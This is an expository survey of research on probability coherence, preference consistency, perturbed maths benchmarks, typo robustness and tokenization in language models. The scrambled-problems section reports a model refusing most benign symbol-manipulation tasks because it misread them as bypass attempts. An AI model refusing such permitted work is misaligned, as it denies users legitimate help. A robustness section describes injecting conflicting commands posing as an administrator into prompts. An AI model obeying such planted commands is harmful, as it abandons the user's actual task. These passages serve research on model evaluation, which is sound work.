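A model can pass some of these checks with uninformative answers. For example, answering 50% to every question never breaks the negation rule. There is also a technical objection to calling a failure a contradiction. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate requests give a model separate contexts, so the laws of probability alone do not require the answers to agree. But the two contexts usually contain the same evidence, since adding "not" to a question gives the model no new information about the event.

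### Noise and stable conflict

Random variation can make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose a model's underlying credences are 0.5 in A and 0.5 in not-A, but each reply is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sum of the two replies will differ from 1 by 0.056 on average. Noise can also reverse an ordering. If the underlying credences are 0.32 for A and 0.30 for "A and B", noise of the same size will make the reply for "A and B" higher than the reply for A 39% of the time.

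Averaging repeated replies separates noise from stable conflict. With 25 replies to each question, the average violation from noise falls from 0.056 to 0.011, while a stable conflict of 0.1 stays at 0.1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) notes that rewarding a model for agreement among samples does not reward coherence across related statements. For example, a model that always answers 0.7 for A and 0.6 for not-A has no variance, and therefore an error-incoherence of zero, even though its two probabilities sum to 1.3 instead of 1.

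Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured the noise in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked Jev whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. By asking everything twice, they estimated that noise alone would produce a gap of only about 0.013. If the gap were entirely noise, averaging the two replies would have cut it to about 0.045. It fell only to 0.063, so nearly all of the conflict was stable across repeated questions.

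A stable conflict can still come from the way an experimenter obtains the probabilities. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. When they took its probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of a reply, the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 0.74 on average. When they had it write out probabilities, the total was 1.05. The total should be 1. The same model erred in opposite directions under the two methods, so the method must cause part of the conflict.

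Jev's answers also depended on wording. With three labels, "not X" means the same thing as "Y or Z", but Jev's answers for the two differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the negation violation. Repeating an identical prompt would not reveal this sensitivity, so a good test also has to reword the question.

### The Bayesian sampler

Even a conflict that survives averaging can come from limited computation. The Bayesian sampler, a theory of human judgment that Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater published in 2020, explains how. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes the theory and applies it to language models.

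In this theory, someone judging how likely an event is draws N mental samples, which we can think of as imagined cases, and counts the S cases in which the event happens. The raw share S/N is unreliable when N is small, since three cases out of three would imply certainty. The person therefore combines the count with a prior expectation, which works like β extra cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't:

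reported probability = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

If the underlying probability is θ, the average report is (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β), which lies between θ and one half. For example, suppose an event with probability 0.1 can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, each with probability 0.05. The table gives the average reports when β = 1.

| Cases imagined (N) | Whole event | Each part | Both parts added | Excess |
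|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.108 | 0.059 | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.102 | 0.001 |

The excess is always β / (N + 2β), so it shrinks as the person imagines more cases. Averaging more answers would not shrink it. A thousand answers that each rest on ten imagined cases would still have an average excess of 0.083.

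The pull towards one half can also be sensible. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the adjustment lowers the average squared error of a judgment based on ten cases from 0.0167 to 0.0139. A resource-rational reasoner limited to ten cases would therefore accept the incoherence.

In a rival theory, probability theory plus noise, people misread each case with probability d, so the average report is (1 − 2d)θ + d. With d = 0.083, this gives the same averages as the sampler at N = 10, but the excess stays at 0.083 however many cases the person considers. The same pattern of answers could therefore come from a limit that more computation removes or from one that it doesn't.

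Zhu and Griffiths looked for the pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, all long since replaced. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One example is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

In the sampler, every positive term adds β / (N + 2β) to the total and every negative term subtracts it. This sum should therefore come out too high, while sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms should average zero. The models' answers followed this pattern, as people's do, and larger models deviated less.

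The result is weak evidence that language models draw anything like mental samples. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data do not distinguish the two theories. They favour the sampler because of a mathematical analogy between next-word prediction and Bayesian inference. Varying the amount of computation behind each answer would separate the theories, but they did not do this.

Jev's probabilities only partly fit the sampler. Those for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, which is what the formula gives for β = 1 and about five samples. But the formula also predicts that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to exactly 1 on average, and Jev's added up to 1.05. Because the sampler's bias cancels out in that sum, a model can pass the negation check and still have the bias. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 passed the check almost perfectly, but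 that result doesn't show whether its probabilities for the parts of an event would add up to more than its probability for the whole.

### Seven frontier models and a hidden cause

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, a single-author preprint, tested whether current models obey the law of total probability when they have to infer a hidden fact. In one question, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless. The prompt gives their track records but not which kind each one is. The model has to estimate the probability that the plant closes, the probabilities that a certain newspaper is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The right answers fit together:

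0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each probability separately, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit the others. Other questions were about faulty machines, battery tests and chains of linked claims. Some gave every number, while others used only words such as "usually".

The *residual* r is the gap between the direct answer and the one that the model's other answers imply. Potash measured it in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. To separate noise from stable conflict, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If r̄ is the average residual for one question and σ² is the variance between wordings, then

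persistent residual² = average of r̄² − σ²/3

The subtraction removes the noise left over after averaging three wordings, so a noisy but coherent model scores about zero.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Noise (σ) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
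| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The least coherent model's mean residual is about 4.5 times that of the most coherent model. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and similar noise, but GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, while Gemini's stay away from zero. Averaging across wordings should therefore help GLM more. The intervals overlap, so this difference is only suggestive. DeepSeek was almost exact on most questions and far off on a few, which raises its persistent residual because that measure gives extra weight to large values.

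The persistent conflicts were mostly specific to particular questions. Haiku's direct answers were slightly too high on average compared with its other answers, and Gemini's were slightly too low, so no fixed correction would remove the conflicts. The Bayesian sampler doesn't explain them well either, because it pulls every answer towards one half and should push different models the same way on the same question.

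The conflicts were also largest where the models had to form their own estimates. On the simplest of the questions that gave every number, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. On linked claims described only in words, the mean residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

Reasoning length did not predict coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, though the seven models differ in many other ways. When Potash compared the three wordings of the same question, the wording that drew more reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers in any model. This comparison covered only 57 questions. Potash also did not vary a model's reasoning budget, so the study does not rule out that a larger budget would help.

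In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The direct answer's average error was two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. Part of this link is automatic, because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. Among the questions with large residuals, the answer built from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku, so splitting a judgment into parts would help Gemini and hurt Haiku.

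DeepSeek's answers to one battery question conflicted for an unusually clear reason. It had to estimate how many batteries would keep their capacity if technicians had to charge all of them slowly. It answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Most of those came from an older production line whose batteries did better with slow charging, so the right answer was 0.605. When asked separately for each component of the correct calculation, DeepSeek gave accurate answers. This was a genuine reasoning error because it had the information it needed but used the wrong procedure. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

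### Preferences on a ladder

Preferences usually have no right answer, but they can still conflict. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have largely transitive preferences, which become more coherent as the models grow. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue that consistency over a fixed list is too easy a test, because a model that passes it may still have preferences that don't extend sensibly to new cases.

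The experiment used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome from worst to best. A model chose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options reversed half the time. Each ladder has a curve for each of the 30 outcomes, showing the percentage of times the model chose each of the seven versions over that outcome. A curve passes if it never falls as the versions improve. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for models tested with reasoning both off and on.

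| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

When GPT-5.4 compared two rungs directly with reasoning off, it preferred the higher one 99.0% of the time, yet only 41.3% of its curves passed, so unclear rungs do not explain the failures. The model could prefer rung 5 to rung 4 and still choose rung 4 over some other outcome more often than it chose rung 5 over that same outcome.

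Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 at every size, and the smallest version with reasoning beat the largest without it. But the gains for Opus and Nemotron were small, and GLM-4.5 got worse. The prompt for the reasoning runs also included an instruction to take time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more computation.

Some of the improvement may come from choices that respond less to the ladder, since a flat curve passes the test. With reasoning on, the share of curves with a statistically significant trend fell in all three GPT-5.4 models, from 77.2% to 66.3% in the largest. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which limits random variation, but they did not reword the rungs, so a fall from one rung to the next could reflect a particular phrase instead of a stable conflict of values.

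The gains also depended on the subject. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Averaged across models, the scores for religion and personal freedom were low with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree about these subjects in the training text, and that reasoning brings out an order the model has already learned but does not create one. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because only one ladder was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

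### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

A test without an answer key would be most useful in forecasting. In 2023, Lukas Fluri and colleagues found that forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1. Paleka and colleagues extended the work to ten checks and counted a failure when a violation was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. On questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check 58% of the time and failed a check using two wordings of the same question 56% of the time. Much of the trouble with negation may therefore come from rewording or from noise between replies rather than from negation itself.

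Newer forecasts are also inconsistent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), by Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar, tested whether betting against the forecasts of 15 models could guarantee a profit. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 14 related questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked, about 40 times the most that rounding could produce. However, variation between replies is another source of noise and could also create a small profit.

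More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, though this depended on the check. Paleka and colleagues measured how consistency violations correlated with the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast. For the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), the correlation was 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. They tested only a limited range of forecasters, and a better model may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

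They then tried to make GPT-4o-mini more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asks the model logically related questions and adjusts the answers to fit one another, so that 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation become about 0.45 and 0.55. Repeating this up to four levels deep used far more computation and made the model more consistent on the targeted checks, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or the accuracy of its forecasts. If the real chance of the event in the example is 0.8, adjusting the two answers only reduces their total squared error from 0.25 to 0.245.

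## Irrelevant sentences and reworded problems

Checks on probabilities compare a model's answers to related questions, and researchers do something similar with school problems. They change a detail that should not affect how to solve a problem, then see whether the model still solves it. If the model got the original right only by remembering the wording or following surface cues, it should fail the changed version.

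Such a change can also make the problem harder. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print a template from GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test of this kind. Here is one problem that fits it:

Sophia can peel 6 shrimps a minute and sauté 30 shrimps in 10 minutes. How long will it take her to peel and sauté 90 shrimps?

Peeling takes 90 / 6 = 15 minutes and sautéing takes (90 / 30) × 10 = 30 minutes, so the answer is 45 minutes. Researchers often mix four kinds of change to problems like this one.

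| Change | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Claire and clams instead of Sophia and shrimps | Very little |
| New numbers | 12 a minute, 45 in 17 minutes, 180 in total | The arithmetic, now 180 / 12 + 4 × 17 = 83 |
| An irrelevant sentence | "Nine of the shrimps are smaller than the rest." | The model has to decide what matters |
| Damaged or reformatted text | Misspelt words, or the words in reverse order | The model has to recover the text, and some of it may be lost |

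If changing only the names lowers a model's accuracy, the model was probably relying on surface features. Each of the other three changes can make the task harder, so a drop in accuracy after any of them needs more explanation.

### GSM-IC and GSM-Symbolic

In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues created GSM-IC by inserting irrelevant sentences into grade-school word problems from GSM-8K. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites GSM-IC as evidence that a single irrelevant clause can sharply reduce accuracy.

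In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh, who later co-authored the Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi, created GSM-Symbolic with colleagues. They turned 100 GSM-8K problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, report that Mirzadeh and colleagues found a consistent drop in accuracy and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning capabilities. In a separate set of problems, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. According to Golsefid, one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

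The drop in scores when names and numbers change does not establish that conclusion. GSM-8K is public, so models may have seen the original problems and their answers in training. That would inflate their scores on the originals, and the lower scores on the variants might then fairly measure how well the models reason. A model that remembers some answers may still be able to work out others.

### How large the drop was

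Długosz and colleagues repeated the main experiment on 20 of the 25 models, all open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They first tested whether each model's drop was larger than chance would produce. At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The 5,000 variants don't remove this uncertainty, because they come from only 100 templates and the 50 versions of a hard problem tend to be hard too.

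Their statistical model therefore gives each template its own difficulty:

log-odds of a right answer = a + bV + u

V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, u is the template's difficulty, and b is the effect of being a variant. To see how much b depended on the choice of problems, they redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times and refitted the model each time.

Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. That count may be too high, because it treats each model separately, and 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average by chance alone. However, a drop that misses significance may still be real. The fall across so many models would be stronger evidence against chance if they had not all taken the same 100 original problems. Anything that made those problems unusually easy would produce a drop in every model.

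The numbers in the problems may have done this. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger ones. At the point where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below a given size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. To measure the effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

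γ = Σ log₁₀ n

In the problem about Sophia's shrimps, γ is 5.2 with the numbers 6, 30, 10 and 90 and 6.2 with 12, 45, 17 and 180, although the steps are the same. When Długosz and colleagues included γ in their statistical model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight remaining language models. They argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as reasoning errors. That depends on how reasoning errors are defined, since a faulty multiplication procedure is also a wrong procedure. But a model that sets up the right calculation and miscalculates 4 × 17 has a different problem from one that sets up the wrong calculation.

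Długosz and colleagues then changed the eight worked examples in the prompt to see what would remove the drop. One version reworded the solutions, and another listed the known quantities and the goal before solving the problem. Two more had the model write a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic.

| Model | What happened | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | The drop survived rewording but not a list of the quantities | Trouble keeping track of which number belongs to what |
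| Phi-2 | The drop survived both changes of wording but not the programs | Weak arithmetic |
| Gemma-2-9B, Mathstral-7B | The drop appeared only with the original prompt, and larger numbers explained little or none of it | Patterns learned from training data |
| Llama-3-8B | The drop appeared only with the original prompt, but new wording led to many empty answers | Trouble following a format while solving a problem |

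These explanations are guesses from behaviour, as Długosz and colleagues acknowledge, and a drop that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. But the table shows why one average cannot settle whether language models reason. Gemma-2B may have needed extra tokens to write down intermediate information, while Phi-2 may have needed a calculator.

Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant-clause set. Their criticism therefore leaves the largest drops in the original study unexplained.

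### Searching for the hardest version

Random variants can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Mondorf and colleagues searched for the names and numbers most likely to cause a failure in each template. Their program changed one detail at a time and kept the versions on which the model's internal activity least resembled its activity when it solved the template correctly. It then changed those versions again, for 15 rounds.

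Llama-3.2-3B scored 17.6% lower on the versions the search explored than on the original problems, and 9.7% lower on random variants. For Qwen2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B lost only 2.3% even after the search. Because the search targets a model's weak points, these figures are a poor guide to its performance on the average problem. The search may also find harder arithmetic, since moderately unusual responses typically contained small calculation errors. The most unusual ones often contained severe failures.

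Mondorf and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems it had got wrong, then tested it on templates not used in this training. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 83.0% after training on the hardest third of the failures, and to 72.9% after training on the easiest third. The model stayed the same size, so its size did not cause most of the errors that disappeared.

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, extend the method to olympiad mathematics. They report that variants of a problem with the same logic can systematically mislead models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. Entrants in their competition must predict, partly from a model's internal activity, whether a model that answers a problem correctly will still do so after such changes. An early method based on signs of confidence in the model's reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50%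 for guessing.

New numbers can make the answer key wrong at this level. One of their templates describes a triangle with adjustable sides and asks for a length as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, with m + n as the answer. The printed program that computes the key tries only denominators below 1,000. Sides of 101, 127 and 40 satisfy the printed constraints but give a denominator of 2,141,085, so the program would mark the right answer wrong. The organisers may filter out such cases, but the example shows why a study of variants has to check its answers as carefully as its questions.

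### Irrelevant sentences in later models

Golsefid changed the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic in several ways, with up to five levels of severity. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. Except in the first row, problems count for more if more of their text changed.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
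| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| New layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences seriously hurt only GPT-4o-mini. Phi-4-mini was the weakest model on the original problems but did no worse with irrelevant sentences, so low ability alone doesn't explain the effect. The reasoning model, o4-mini, was hardly affected, but Golsefid did not test it with reasoning turned off, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

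These results do not contradict the drops of up to 65% in the older study. Mirzadeh and colleagues used clauses that seemed relevant, whereas Golsefid had a language model check that each added sentence was irrelevant. This check makes the test fairer, but it may also have removed the sentences most likely to mislead a model.

A sentence added as a distraction can change how a sensible reader interprets the question. "Nine of the shrimps are smaller than the rest" doesn't affect Sophia's cooking time, but if the sentence were "Nine of the shrimps have gone off", a reader might assume that she throws those nine away and cooks 81, which takes 13.5 + 27 = 40.5 minutes. People usually mention a detail because it matters, and school problems rarely include numbers that the solver doesn't need. A model that answers 40.5 may have reasoned well about a different question, which is the last of Stanovich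 and West's four explanations for a wrong answer.

An experimenter can test for this by telling the model that some details may not matter. If the model then ignores the irrelevant sentence, the original error probably came from how it read the question. If it still subtracts nine because some shrimps are small, a wrong procedure is the more likely cause. Asking people how they read each problem would also help. Golsefid acknowledges that people have not yet checked the language model's judgments.

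The same difficulty is greater with the conflicting instructions. These range from a mild suggestion to a command presented as coming from an administrator, and a model must always ignore them to match the answer key. Every model did worse, but the score partly measures which instruction a model follows, and a model that obeys the command may still understand the mathematics.

Golsefid also made changes that *should* affect the answer, by making the problems unanswerable. When essential information was missing, all four models declined to answer or pointed out the gap at least 92% of the time. When a problem contained an impossible premise, three models detected it only 7–8% of the time, and Phi-4-mini 47%. The prompt told the models to return a final number, which may have encouraged them to calculate anyway. Still, the result shows a weakness in tests that reward only unchanged answers,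 because a model that ignored every odd sentence would pass them but miss a sentence that makes a problem impossible.

### Scrambled problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without changing the mathematics. Their 13 transformations included putting "not not" before words, reversing the word order, mixing two problems together and writing the text along a winding path through a grid. Where a transformation needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule, so the model had to recover the problem and then solve it.

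GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 52%. Golikov and colleagues attribute Claude's drop to refusals, which count as wrong answers. Claude refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to bypass its restrictions. Its 52% drop is therefore weak evidence of how well it can solve scrambled problems. All three models are older than the versions in Potash's tests of coherence, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

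Open models did much worse. Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Golikov and colleagues conclude that these models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting, but the test requires models to decode the text as well as solve the problem. On one set of problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from recovering the text.

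Some of the open models' errors may also be resource-limited. Decoding a long problem letter by letter uses many tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it reached the 32,000-token limit. They did not repeat these tests with a larger limit. A useful follow-up would be to have the model write out the decoded problem and then solve it from a fresh prompt. If it did both correctly, it had both skills but failed to combine them in one response.

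Golikov and colleagues tried to avoid the decoding problem by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. Here the irrelevant text includes the model's own work on the earlier problems. All five open models did worse on the last problem than on a problem given alone. Where the researchers measured attention, the middle and late layers still directed 10% to 16.5% of it to the earlier problems. This fits their view that old reasoning distracts the model but doesn't prove it, because a model that has already solved three problems also has fewer tokens left for the fourth, and some responses reached the token limit.

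### Typing errors and the effect of reasoning

To test whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to a change in a problem, an experimenter needs to score the model on both the original and changed problems, with reasoning off and on. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports all four scores for typing errors.

They first tested four open models. In one condition, they replaced a letter or digit with a neighbouring key in 10% of the words. In another, they swapped two adjacent characters, and in a third, they added fillers such as "um". On GSM-8K, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with swapped characters. It scored 84.0% with fillers, so extra words alone did almost no harm.

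Accuracy depends more on what the errors damage than on how many there are. Swapped characters made 77% of previously correct answers wrong when they affected a number, compared with 33% when they affected only other words. Zhu and colleagues also used problems from GSM-IC, which contain both useful and irrelevant sentences. Damaging the useful content lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, while damaging an irrelevant sentence of equal length lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

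They then tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and with reasoning effort set to high. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM-8K and the average across GSM-8K and three other tests, which cover reading, everyday physical knowledge and choosing how a passage continues.

| Text | Average, off | Average, on | GSM-8K, off | GSM-8K, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.8 | 90.5 | 97 | 96 |
| Wrong keys | 81.5 | 75.8 | 93 | 87 |
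| Swapped characters | 85.8 | 81.8 | 82 | 73 |

On average, reasoning widened the gap. The evidence is limited because each test had only 100 questions. The difference between 81.5% and 75.8% is about two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, and the differences on GSM-8K are less certain.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning carries early misreadings through more steps, but on GSM-8K there may be a simpler cause. Suppose swapping two digits turns "17 minutes" into "71 minutes" in the problem about 180 clams. The correct answer to the altered problem is 15 + 4 × 71 = 299 minutes, but the answer key still has 83. Zhu and colleagues point out that a damaged number usually looks like any other number, so nothing in the text reveals the original. A model that reasons more carefully will reach 299 more reliably and be marked wrong.

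This is a data limit in Norman and Bobrow's sense, so the remaining error doesn't reveal a defective procedure. But lost numbers can't explain the whole pattern. Questions on the test of how a passage continues rarely depend on a number, yet wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's score there by 6 points without reasoning and 23 points with it.

Reasoning seems to help when a reader can work out the damaged words from their context. On the test of everyday physical knowledge, mistyped letters lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 16 points without reasoning and by 8 with it. Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference on the same test with the older GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell by 15 points when it answered directly and by 7 when it wrote out a chain of thought. If larger samples confirm this, about half of the error that mistyping causes on that test is resource-limited.

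The gap between accuracy on clean and altered text can be misleading when reasoning also changes accuracy on the clean text. On GSM-8K, swapping characters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 42% to 40% when it answered directly, and from 90% to 70% when it wrote out its reasoning. The gap grew from 2 points to 20, even though reasoning improved accuracy on both versions. When the model answered directly, it solved so few of the clean problems that its accuracy had little room to fall.

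The clearest evidence on how irrelevant sentences affect reasoning comes from Gema and colleagues' fruit-counting questions, where these sentences lowered some models' accuracy more as the models reasoned for longer. This decline is a genuine reasoning error because the models used the extra computation badly, and neither lost information nor a shortage of tokens can explain it.

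## Letter counting and tokenization

People can read misspelled text letter by letter, but a language model never receives letters. Many people blame this for the best-known trivial failure of language models, miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The correct answer is three, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that models could not give it until recently.

### How a model receives "strawberry"

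Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most tokenizers use *byte-pair encoding*, which builds a vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together and then merging the results into longer chunks. Common words usually become a single token, and rarer words become several. Suppose a tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", though the split varies between models. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, say 41,207 and 9,318, and the network looks up a list of learned values for each number.

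A model that receives "berry" as the number 9,318 can't read the letters from that number. To count the r's in "strawberry", it must have learned from its training text that "straw" has one and "berry" has two. It has some chances to learn this, because people sometimes spell words out and tokenizers split related words in different places. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) cites research that traces models' knowledge of spelling to these different splits.

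If the model knows the count for each token, the rest is addition. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, states this as a proposition. Let #ₐ(x) be the number of times the letter a occurs in the text x, and let t₁, t₂, …, tₙ be the texts of the tokens. Then

#ₐ(t₁t₂…tₙ) = #ₐ(t₁) + #ₐ(t₂) + … + #ₐ(tₙ)

Joining tokens neither adds nor removes letters, so the number of times a letter appears in a text is the sum of its counts in the tokens. For the r's in "strawberry", the sum is 1 + 2 = 3.

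A table of letter counts for every token would also be small. For 256,000 tokens and 26 letters, it would have about 6.7 million entries, about a thousandth of the number of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. A single forward pass could add up the entries. Tokenization therefore hides the letters but does not make counting them impossible, though Boman's proposition does not show that any trained model has learned such a table.

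Finding a letter's position in a word takes more information than counting how often it appears. The last r in "strawberry" is at position 8, counting from 0. That is the five letters of "straw" plus position 3 within "berry". To work this out, a model has to know the length of the earlier tokens and the order of the letters in "berry".

### Four explanations and their tests

| Explanation | Why the model miscounts | Test | Result in its favour |
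|---|---|---|---|
| The letters are not visible | It handles "straw" and "berry" as wholes | Separate the letters or change the tokenizer | Accuracy rises |
| It has not learned the spelling | It does not know that "berry" has two r's | Have it spell the word, or train it on spelling | It misspells the word, or counts better after the training |
| It is bad at counting | It knows the letters but loses the total | Count items that are already separate tokens | The errors remain |
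| It knows the answer but does not use it | The right count is inside the network but does not reach the output | Read and alter the internal activity | The right count is there when the answer is wrong |

These explanations overlap, since hidden letters are a problem only for a model that has not learned the spelling or cannot use it. Writing the word as "s t r a w b e r r y" both makes the letters visible and gives the model the spelling, so an improvement fits either explanation. Asking the model to spell the word first is more informative, because a model that spells it correctly has learned the letters. It then has each letter in its context, so if it still miscounts, the error is in the counting.

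Results from fine-tuning, or extra training on a narrow task, need similarly careful interpretation. If a model trained only to spell also gets better at counting letters, part of the problem was that it didn't know how words are spelled. Training it on letter counts could help under any of the four explanations, so improvement from that training wouldn't distinguish between them.

Boman objects that separating the letters changes the input string as well as its tokens. A cleaner test would give the model the same word split into different tokens, such as "str" and "awberry", but only some models accept token IDs directly. Boman also suggests putting a correct spelling into the model's working and then corrupting it. If the count follows the corrupted spelling, the model is using the written spelling. Boman has not yet published results from these tests.

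A model that spells the word first can still misspell it. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) includes reasoning in which a model calls "strawberry" an eight-letter word and spells it s-t-r-a-w-b-r-e-r. The model then produces the correct spelling, counts ten letters, and writes that it may have the wrong word. The misspelling has three r's, as the correct spelling does, so a tester who checked only the number of r's would have missed the error.

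### What separating the letters does

In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's presented in four formats. In an ordinary string such as "abaab", the tokenizer can merge several letters into one token. Adding a space or comma between letters prevents most of these merges, although the tokenizer often attaches the separator to a letter. The fourth format gave every letter its own token. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 strings per condition, with and without written reasoning.

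| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, reasoning | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| One token per letter | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

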